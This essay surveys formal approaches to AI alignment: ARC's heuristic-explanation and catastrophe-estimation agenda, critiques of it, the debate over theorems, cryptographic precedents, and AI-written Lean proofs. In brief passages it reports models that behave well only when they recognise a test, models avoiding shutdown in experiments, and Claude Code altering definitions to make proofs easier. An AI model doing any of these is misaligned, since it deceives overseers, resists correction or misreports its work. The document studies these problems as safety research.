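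The most direct proof is to run the network on every input. For four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million inputs, which a computer can manage, but for 20 numbers there are about 10^36, which is too many to run. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is roughly to give larger numbers more weight and copy the most heavily weighted number to the output. If we can prove from the parameters that the network does both, we don't have to run it on every input.

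Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. Proofs may therefore be useful even when nobody needs the guarantee, because a compact proof with a tight bound is good evidence that researchers have understood the network.

The main obstacle was noise, meaning small leftover effects with no apparent structure. Suppose the part of the network we understand favours the right answer by 5 points, and 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the terms usually total about 1 in either direction, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof that doesn't examine the terms individually has to allow for all 100 being negative, which would subtract 10. The proof then fails for an input that the network almost certainly gets right.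 In a deeper network, these allowances compound from layer to layer.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC, which Christiano founded, hopes to avoid this problem by not requiring proof. Its researchers look for heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. In the example, a heuristic estimate would treat the 100 signs as independent, which puts the chance that they cancel the 5-point advantage at about 1 in 3.5 million.

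An estimate like this can be wrong because the leftover terms might have a common cause. If someone finds one, they can add it to the explanation and recalculate. A correct proof never needs this kind of revision, but it may be far too long to find, or may not exist.

ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. An explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to make predictions. Most interpretability research instead tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

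The plan assumes that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe, without a proof, that a tenth of the digits of π are 3s. If 11% were, they would expect someone to be able to explain why.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit has 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. A circuit that shuffled its inputs at random would send each of these to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability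 of none is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits do have this property for a simple reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program with two features:

- For every circuit with the property, some short explanation makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes it accept.

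Here "short" and "efficient" mean that the length and running time grow no faster than some power of the circuit's size.

If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim about proofs that most researchers believe is false. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently, and coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. One input that breaks the property is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it. Proving that a circuit has the property requires ruling out every such input, which ARC shows is as hard as any problem in coNP.

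The weaker version lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property, so acceptance means only that a circuit plausibly has it. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern. We would expect one case that breaks the property on average, which leaves about a 37% chance of none. The checker has to accept such circuits because some of them do have the property, and there may be no further explanation of why.

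ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Its researchers would want to know if the conjecture were false, since they might lose confidence that networks have explanations in ARC's sense. Even if the conjecture is true, it establishes only that short explanations exist, and finding them could still take too long.

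### Matching random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has measured its estimates against a simple competitor, which is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the "matching sampling principle". For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights and an explanation no more than a constant factor longer than the weights. If it is allowed as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, it should achieve

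(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output.

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator must be at least as accurate as an average of 10,000 runs, and take about the same time.

The principle as stated so far is trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, and judges the estimator by its average error across them.

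The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a crude explanation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its estimate for only those 100 inputs, which raises the average from 0 to 100/2^100, still practically 0.

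This looks unreasonable if the network always outputs 1, but ARC argues that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, which the estimator should have been given. The strictness is meant to protect against a network that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A mechanistic estimator can't treat good behaviour on a sample of inputs as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere unless the network's structure also gives a reason to expect it.

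### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling is least useful for rare disasters. In an example from ARC, a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each condition holds for one input in a million. Someone who understands the model well enough to see that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities to get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, whereas observing one catastrophe would take about 10^18.

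The estimate is this low mainly because it assumes the three conditions are independent. The three probabilities alone prove only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million. If the same inputs trigger all three conditions, for instance because the model checks for a particular signal, the risk is exactly one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A useful explanation therefore has to capture every important connection of this kind, including those the model would have an incentive to hide.

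If ARC could make such estimates reliably, developers could train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe without waiting for one to occur. They would still need a program that recognises catastrophes. ARC suggests building one from weaker models that investigate each output at length, and acknowledges that a smarter model might fool the program.

### Results for random networks

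The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron (MLP) when its inputs follow a normal distribution. In an MLP, every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer.

The calculation is easy for one neuron. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006. The calculation becomes harder after the first layer, because the values no longer follow a normal distribution and they depend on each other.

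Wu and colleagues describe each layer's values by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

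For a network of width n (n neurons per layer), sampling takes time on the order of n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes only n/ε², which at a width of 1,000 is a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors. The theorem is about the average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, and it assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial function. In experiments on networks with ordinary max(0, z) neurons, a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage was larger for rarer events.

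The method's main weakness is deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network of width n with L hidden layers, using cumulants up to order K gives a squared error, relative to the output's variance, of at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Ignoring the constant, at width 256 and K = 3, this bound is about 1 in 262,000 for four layers and 1 in 512 for 32. Sampling would need about 262,000 runs to match the first figure but only 512 to match the second.

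A public contest in 2026 produced a similar pattern. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks, using any method within a fixed computing budget. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, cites a test in which the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The top entrants had published nothing, so only their own teams knew what methods they had used.

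For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This made the ratio of depth to width 1/64, the same as in the four-layer experiments. 504aldo, an entrant ranked about tenth, reported in *Everything we tried* that a method based on third-order cumulants beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200. This is good evidence that ARC's approach can beat sampling when networks are wide relative to their depth. It is weaker evidence for a purely mechanistic approach, because the entry also used some constants fitted to eight example networks.

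### From random weights to trained ones

Random networks are convenient to start with because they usually have little structure to explain. Training creates structure, along with the behaviour that matters for safety. ARC is betting that researchers can start with a good estimator for the random initial weights and adapt it after each training step.

In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on one small case, a network with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training can make the higher-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC instead summarises the network by the coefficients of a polynomial, which it supplies as the explanation. It still lacked an efficient way to turn those coefficients into an estimate when the hidden layer is large but not enormous. When ARC announced the contest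 in 2026, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, even for tiny models.

To explain a model as large as today's, ARC would run a second algorithm during training that builds the explanation by recording structure as it appears. This would roughly double the computation needed for training. ARC has a further reason to follow the training process, because cryptographic results indicate that no efficient method can find some kinds of hidden behaviour by inspecting a finished network.

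In 2026 a researcher at ARC gave an account of everything the plan needs and how far each part had got:

| What the plan needs | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's weights | Strong results for random networks |
| A way to find structure during training and pass it to the estimator | No non-trivial case that the researchers fully understand |
| A way to deal with real-world inputs | Very little work so far, though the problems have become more concrete |
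| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, in this researcher's view |
| Optionally, a way to detect good results produced by the wrong mechanism | No precise statement of the problem |

Most of the plan's safety value depends on the rows below the first. The same account calls continued failure on simple examples of learned structure a "huge red flag".

### Matolcsi's objections

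David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical of its plan. He puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero, while people at ARC usually put it at 10% to 20%.

Some of the doubts concern the no-coincidence principle itself. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC looked for a simple heuristic argument for it and could not find one. They may have missed one, so this isn't a counterexample, but it casts some doubt on a plan that assumes simple explanations always exist.

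The objection that worried Matolcsi most concerns facts a network learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and nothing in the network explains why a man of that name became president. An explanation of the network has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first but not the second.

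A related worry was that a search for the best explanation of a model might put its effort in the wrong place. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. The search might use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which played no part in the model's behaviour, and never explain the part that matters for deception.

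An ARC researcher agreed at the time that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts. But in 2026 ARC set a bolder goal, which is to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, and to accept brute facts only about where the inputs come from. Its researchers would prefer the simplest facts that account for the data, such as "Obama" following "Barack", over a claim like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

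They also no longer plan to divide the effort in the way that troubled Matolcsi. A single explanation, about as large as the model, should cover the model's structure, and the estimator would work out unstructured details when a question requires them. They still have to choose which facts about the data to learn.

In its 2026 account, ARC gives a reason to treat the model and its data differently. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. It may therefore be safe to learn about the data from samples while still requiring a mechanistic explanation of the model. This argument is persuasive for estimating how often homework questions appear, but less so when the inputs come from attackers or other AI systems.

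Matolcsi also asked what an explanation can cover when a model uses the internet, consults people or builds another AI. ARC would learn facts about tools and websites from data, much as the model does. ARC offers no guarantee that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds.

These replies make the plan clearer and easier to test, but they move more of the difficulty to the first step. If every computational regularity in a network must have an explanation that the estimator can use, researchers can no longer set aside an awkward case as a brute fact. Christiano considers it very likely that such explanations exist, but thinks finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. Matolcsi proposed, as a milestone, finding a single method that explains several small networks, each trained on a different algorithmic task. Matolcsi wrote that success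 would be a surprise and would give some hope for more realistic cases.

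## Can theorems about idealised systems inform decisions about real ones?

Matolcsi and Christiano disagree about one research plan, but people have argued for years about formal work on alignment as a whole. The argument is about how much a theorem about an idealised system can help someone decide whether to train or release a real one. Hardly anyone disputes that the theorems are correct.

### The case for theorems

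A test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Engineers who run a sorting program on a million lists know that it sorted those lists, while a proof that the program is correct covers lists of every length. Defenders of formal work on alignment likewise want an argument for safety that still holds when a system becomes more capable, meets situations unlike its training, or builds a successor. They doubt that less rigorous arguments can provide this.

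In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse asks for quantitative guarantees that rest on "explicit, auditable assumptions". Developers who rely on tests also make assumptions, such as that new situations will resemble the tested ones, but they don't have to write them down. A theorem comes with a list of conditions, so a reviewer can ask for evidence that each one holds.

Some defenders also think theory can come before engineering. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains why he has no experiments planned. Natural scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, he argues, we already know the laws (the mathematics of computation and learning algorithms) and have to work out which phenomena will follow. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to see what it does would be too dangerous.

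Vanessa Kosoy gave a related reason in an interview with Will Petillo: measured trends can break when a system enters a new regime. Someone who has watched water warm by one degree a minute from 20°C to 90°C might predict that it will reach 120°C half an hour later, but it will be boiling at 100°C. Kosoy supports experiments, but thinks theory is further behind and that researchers need it to know how far an experimental result extends.

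Theory can also inform decisions without certifying anything. In *How theory can help AI safety*, Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, hopes for qualitative results rather than numbers that engineers can plug in. Programmers avoid algorithms whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, without calculating how many seconds they will take. Chaos theory, combined with measurements of the atmosphere, gives forecasters a strong reason not to try to predict the weather a month ahead. A theorem might similarly give developers a reason to drop one kind of design or invest in another. The theorem's conditions would still have to be roughly right, but much less would depend on them than in a certificate. Dovetail concedes that many beliefs about AI risk depend on what an agent with a slightly wrong utility function would do to the future, and that no theorem yet settles this.

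### The case against

In one long reply to Altair, a reader who does not work on AI safety mainly objects that for every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, a great many similar-looking ones don't, and only evidence can tell them apart. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest, so theory looks more reliable than it is.

The reader also rejects the claim that there is nothing to experiment on. Humans are intelligent and partly behave like agents, and so do current AI systems, which are easy to test. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, there seems to be little reason to trust it about the first very powerful AI. Experiments could also show in which respects such systems behave like agents, which the theory would otherwise have to assume.

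Altair replied that by "experiments" he meant things like training networks, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions fit the world, but after more than three years he has no theory that makes claims strong enough to test. That fairly describes early research, but it leaves developers with nothing to act on yet, and outsiders can't check his private judgement about which assumptions fit.

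Critics also worry about what a model leaves out. Altair points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But they had years of laboratory measurements to work from, and an omission could still ruin a calculation. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert.

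Assumptions about people are especially hard to get right. Skalse accepts this, and remarks that a complete model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would amount to solving how to build artificial general intelligence. Any usable model of people will therefore be somewhat wrong. Kosoy hopes that a good general definition of an agent will include humans, so that nobody has to catalogue their biases one by one, but she has not yet produced such a definition.

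### Does extrapolation need theorems?

Kosoy debated this with Rohin Shah, who had also criticised the coherence arguments. Kosoy claimed that nobody can extrapolate from experiments without theory. Shah asked what, then, did not require a mathematical theory, and Kosoy mentioned having made a sandwich that morning. Shah replied that the ingredients had presumably never been in quite that arrangement before, so Kosoy had extrapolated without a theorem. This raises the question of why that kind of reasoning should be trusted for sandwiches but not for AI risk.

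Kosoy replied in *The reasonable effectiveness of mathematics* that making a sandwich resembles tasks people have always done and doesn't depend on a long series of inferences. AI risk is unlike anything our ancestors faced, and it takes years of study just to understand the question. Mathematics helps because it lets the reasoner and other people inspect every step of the reasoning.

Writing an informal argument as a proof can make its reasoning much more reliable. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is only about 36%. If a proof raises each step to 99.9%, that chance rises to 98%. A mathematician objected in the comments that research mathematics also relies on intuition and unstated context. Another replied that people still agree much more easily about whether a proof is valid than about whether an informal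 argument is, so much so that computers can check proofs. The reply is convincing about the steps, but a proof doesn't make its premises more likely to be true.

Shah doubted the premises, arguing that in a complex environment people either can't prove anything or prove something from unrealistic assumptions. His example was resonance, in which small pushes that match a structure's natural rhythm make it swing further and further. Before anyone had seen resonance bring down a bridge, a proof that a bridge was safe would have ignored it. Kosoy answered that resonance appears in even the simplest model of a vibrating object. A proof that the bridge stays stable under all forces within a given range of strengths and frequencies would therefore rule out a collapse from resonance, even if nobody had thought of it. This is a good answer for dangers that follow from the model's equations, but not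 for dangers the model leaves out, such as rust.

Shah also argued that a less reliable method can be the better choice if it is easier to achieve. Suppose we have to say whether 21 hidden coin tosses came up mostly heads or mostly tails. One machine is easy to build and reports each toss with a 1% chance of error. Another never makes mistakes, but we have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Using the easy machine, we get the right answer about 97% of the time. If we try to build the perfect one, we are right 75% of the time, because we have to guess whenever we fail to finish it.

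The easy machine does well because its errors are random and seldom change the majority. Suppose an opponent can see all the tosses and falsify one report. About a third of the time the tosses split 11 to 10, and the opponent can reverse the answer. Even if the machine makes no other errors, it is right only 66% of the time, so the hard machine is the better choice. Shah's comparison is therefore persuasive for ordinary mistakes but much weaker for a system that might choose where to fail.

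Kosoy later wrote that none of the main participants seemed to have changed their views much. At least one has done so since. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had criticised "realism about rationality", roughly the view that intelligence has a simple underlying theory, but he now holds something very close to that view.

### Can people correct failures afterwards?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can recover from their mistakes. If they can notice a failure, fix it and try again, they will probably learn more from real systems than from an idealised model. Defenders of theorems generally accept this. They think theory matters most if AI improves too suddenly for people to learn from each generation, or if developers can't recover from the first serious failure.

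In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares argues that for at least some aspects of a system's design, people will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. One critic replies that anyone who thinks there is only one attempt should look for ways to get more. For example, developers could give each new model access to the world gradually and study it closely at every stage.

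Experience so far gives the critics some support. When tests showed models avoiding shutdown, researchers eliminated the behaviour in the models they studied by giving clearer instructions. But developers can correct only the failures they see. Kosoy calls trial and error a "bandaid" because developers may eventually miss a problem until it is too late, or notice one and have no idea how to fix it. They would miss the problem, for example, in a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

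Defenders of theory face a difficulty too, because theory is most valuable for systems that nobody can safely test, and those are the systems for which there is the least evidence that a theorem's conditions hold. How much this matters depends on how badly the theorem's conclusion fails when a condition is slightly false.

### When an assumption is nearly true

Suppose we assume that a cleaning robot never breaks the vase when it cleans, and we prove from this that the vase will survive tonight's cleaning and that it will survive forever. In fact, each cleaning has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase.

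| Conclusion | If the chance of breakage is zero | If it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The vase survives tonight | 100% | 99.9999% |
| It survives 10,000 nights (27 years) | 100% | 99% |
| It survives a million nights | 100% | 37% |
| It survives forever | 100% | 0% |

A small error in the assumption causes a small error in the conclusion about tonight, but any error at all invalidates the conclusion about all future time. An owner who expects to keep the robot for ten years can rely on the first conclusion and ignore the second.

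Other theorems become gradually less accurate as a system departs from their assumptions, then fail abruptly past some point. Many results about training assume that the weights change continuously, whereas real training moves in steps. For example, a network might have one weight x and a loss of x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. With continuous training, x always shrinks towards zero. With steps of size η, each update multiplies x by 1 − η. If η is 0.1, x falls from 1 to about 0.005 after 50 steps, close to the 0.007 that the continuous theory predicts. If η is 2.1, each update multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117. The continuous theory is a good guide when η is small but useless once η exceeds 2, because each step then moves x further from zero.

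Whether an assumption is "nearly true" depends on how the error is measured. Suppose the owner's reward function gives careful cleaning 0.001 and careless cleaning 0, while the learned function gives them 0 and 0.001. Each number is off by only 0.001, but an agent that maximises the learned function always chooses wrongly. If the learned function instead gives careful cleaning 1,000 and careless cleaning 0, one number is far off, but the agent always chooses correctly. Skalse uses such cases to argue that numerical distance is the wrong way to compare reward functions. He replaces it with a distance that bounds regret, and his theorems show that inferring values from behaviour can be brittle.

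Kosoy recommends calculating how far each assumption can be from true before the conclusion fails, then checking by other means that the real error is smaller. Engineers already do this for filters and control systems. In the training example, the calculation gives a limit of 2, and anyone can look up the step size. This seems to me the most useful answer to the critics, because it turns a vague complaint about realism into something people can measure. But it requires a theorem with a known margin and a measurable error, and alignment work seldom has both.

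### What cryptography shows

In the comments on *A brief case for theorems*, a reader listed several kinds of security, from crash tests to nuclear launch codes, and could not think of any in which proving theorems was very helpful. Others suggested aircraft, trains and cryptography as examples. Kosoy also treats cryptography as a model, because its arguments often rest on conjectures with strong evidence behind them. Cryptography is a good test case for alignment because capable opponents are always trying to break it.

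A security proof typically shows that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a well-known problem. Digital signatures, which show who sent a message, are one example. In a simple version of a scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the signer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product n. To sign a number m, the signer finds a number s whose square leaves a remainder of m when divided by n. The secret primes make this easy, and anyone can check the signature by squaring s. The theorem is that anyone who could forge such signatures could also factor n.

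Let n be 77. We secretly pick 9 and square it to get 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. We then ask a forger to sign the number 4. The valid signatures are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The forger can't tell that we started from 9, so half the time we get 2 or 75. If we get 2, then 9 − 2 = 7, which is a factor of 77. If we get 75, then 75 − 9 = 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and there is a fast way to find shared factors. If we get 9 or 68, we learn nothing and try again with another number. After 20 attempts, the chance that we still have no factor is about one in a million.

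Cryptographers call this a reduction. Forgery might still be possible, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the reduction confines the doubt to that one problem, which mathematicians can study separately.

A reduction also depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose the signer will sign any number people send. An attacker can pick 9, send in 4, and use the genuine signature to factor 77 by the same calculation. An attacker who can choose what gets signed can therefore break the scheme using the same argument that shows it is safe from attackers who can't. Practical versions scramble each message before signing it, so attackers can't choose the number. The program that carries out the scheme must also be correct, because attackers often exploit mistakes in it without solving any hard problem.

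### HAWK and the lattice results

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. Its security rests on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two of them. *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (The Hacker News, 2026) recounts that Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice would make the problem much easier by roughly halving the number of dimensions an attacker has to deal with. They had no such symmetry for HAWK and said their result did not affect it.

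Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later found one, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and the company published the attack in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices. Two of the model's agents explored the key idea, and one made it work after the other had dismissed it too early.

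The estimated computation needed to recover a key changed as follows. The figures for HAWK-256 are in units of work, and the others are in elementary logical operations.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version for practising attacks | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic's attack on HAWK-256 takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed, 2^64 units of work would take about 28,000 years. Attacking the larger versions would still take far too much computation to be practical. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of HAWK's appeal. Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the competition.

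The attack showed that the hard problem was easier for HAWK's particular lattices than people had believed. It did not expose an error in a proof. Defenders of formal work can fairly point out that an earlier theorem had identified exactly what an attacker should look for, and that public review found the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK. But the assumption was wrong even though it was precise and specialists had examined it for years. Assumptions about how training shapes a network are much vaguer, and few people are trying to refute them. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier competition, fared worse than HAWK. Anthropic recalls that researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop.

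In November Anthropic published four more papers, based on work by an internal Claude model, about the lattice problems behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make encryption more efficient. One paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method once they are large enough. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that at the sizes used in practice, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

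Both statements can be true because the new algorithm's advantage is asymptotic. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^(10(log₂ n)²). The new attack is slower at n = 1,024, where it takes 2^1000 steps against the old one's 2^256, but faster at n = 65,536, where it takes 2^2560 against 2^16384. Likewise, a safety guarantee that holds only in the limit may not apply at the sizes that exist.

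The results still changed how much experts trust particular assumptions. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers supported. The review group expects the attack to improve. It recommends moving to the new standards anyway, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends designing systems that can switch schemes quickly, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. If two assumptions each have an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance that both are false is 0.25%.

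Developers could apply that last piece of advice to alignment by combining safeguards that don't share an assumption. Other parts of the precedent carry over less well. "Forging a signature" has an exact definition, while "harming people" doesn't. The signer picks the secret primes at random, whereas training selects a network for how well it scores, which may favour the cases a theorem leaves out. Cryptographers can usually replace a scheme that fails, but not always in time. A security executive quoted in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* warns that thieves may steal encrypted data now and decrypt it later, and no new standard will protect data they have already stolen.

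### Turing and the steam engine

Altair's favourite precedent is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what machines can and cannot compute in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and apparently without needing experiments. Theory did precede engineering in this case, but Turing started by analysing what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, so he had a familiar example to check his definition against. Altair's critic suspects that computation is also unusually easy to define neatly, and that agency may be more like the many intuitive ideas that nobody has managed to formalise. Nobody can know in advance which of these agency resembles.

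In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) prefers the steam engine as an analogy. Engineers improved it by tinkering and ran it at ever higher pressures without understanding why it worked. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. The science that explained heat and pressure came decades later.

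Hoogland tells the story to show why AI needs deeper theory, but it also supports the critics, since the first safety measures required no thermodynamics. Engineers could learn from each explosion because it was local and left wreckage to examine. Theory became more valuable later, when engineers wanted to predict how engines would behave under untried conditions.

Hoogland's own research combines the two approaches. Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is not how developers train neural networks. Researchers use the theory to predict, for example, when this learner will switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more accurate one, and then check whether networks trained in the ordinary way do the same.

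## If AI can prove hard theorems, what still limits formal safety work?

AI systems can now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a shortage of people who can find proofs no longer explains slow progress in alignment theory. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes that this establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a Millennium Prize problem. The paper describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements from Google DeepMind and others. The AI system AlphaProof Nexus attempted the whole collection and solved open problems including nine posed by Paul Erdős.

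Researchers often write such proofs in Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Lean has had bugs that made it accept invalid proofs, but even a kernel with no bugs can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means.

Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose someone defines a robot's breakage rate as the number of vases it has broken divided by the number of rooms it has cleaned. A robot that has never cleaned a room then has a rate of 0/0 = 0, and Lean will accept a proof that its rate is below 1%. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* recommends treating formal definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms.

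Proving is one of four tasks that a formal guarantee requires:

| Task | Example with the cleaning robot | How people find mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing definitions | "Harm" means a broken vase | Judgement, helped by test cases |
| Stating the theorem | The chance of harm in one job is at most 5% | Comparing the formal statement with the intended one |
| Proving the theorem | A calculation from assumed breakage rates | A proof checker |
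| Applying the theorem | The real breakage rates match the assumed ones | Measurement |

AI has made theorems much easier to prove and formal statements quicker to draft, though people still have to check those statements. It has helped much less with choosing definitions and with the bridging assumption in the last row.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a mathematician asks Levine's hypothetical tool for proving inequalities to show that x² ≥ x for every number in a calculation, and the tool proves it only for whole numbers. The proof is correct, but the inequality fails at x = 1/2.

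Levine uses the tool to show how failures in use can expose mistakes made earlier in development. Besides proving too weak a statement, the tool might fail when a denominator is zero because such cases were rare in training. Its final test might miss this failure if the test problems are too similar to the training problems. The tool might also score highly because its benchmark consists of short, standard problems.

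Real formal libraries have similar problems. Reservoir's *formal-mathfin*, a library of financial mathematics, records 804 results and labels 19 as proving less than the theorem they are named after. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. More than four fifths of these mismatches came from errors in translating a clear statement into Lean. In other cases, the original statement was incomplete or wrong. Attempts to formalise one of Erdős's problems showed that it needed several extra conditions, including one to exclude cases where the answer was trivially no.

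Automated provers help find such errors. The maintainers regularly run them on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements. They also test definitions by proving simple facts about them. For example, a definition of "prime" is wrong if it makes 9 prime. But people agree less about what counts as harm or as an agent than mathematicians do about what a prime is. Test cases also cover only situations somebody thought of.

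An AI may also change a statement to make it easier to prove. In the Manifund grant proposal *Formalizing Mathematical AI Safety Research in Lean*, a mathematician reports that Claude Code occasionally altered definitions to simplify a proof. Under the proposal, people would write the definitions and theorems in one file, AI would write the proofs in another, and a separate program would check that the second file proves exactly what the first one states. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a similar safeguard because it used a formal statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes.

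Machine-checked proofs help most when the statement is much shorter than the proof. A guarantee about a power grid may not have that advantage, because its statement has to include a model of the grid. People would then have to check a long document full of engineering assumptions, and a machine-checked proof would not make that quicker.

### Alignment theory checked by machine

The largest case from 2026 concerns programs that read each other's code and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proved that programs can cooperate without being exploited if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. Their programs might have to search forever, but Andrew Critch extended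 the result to searches of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

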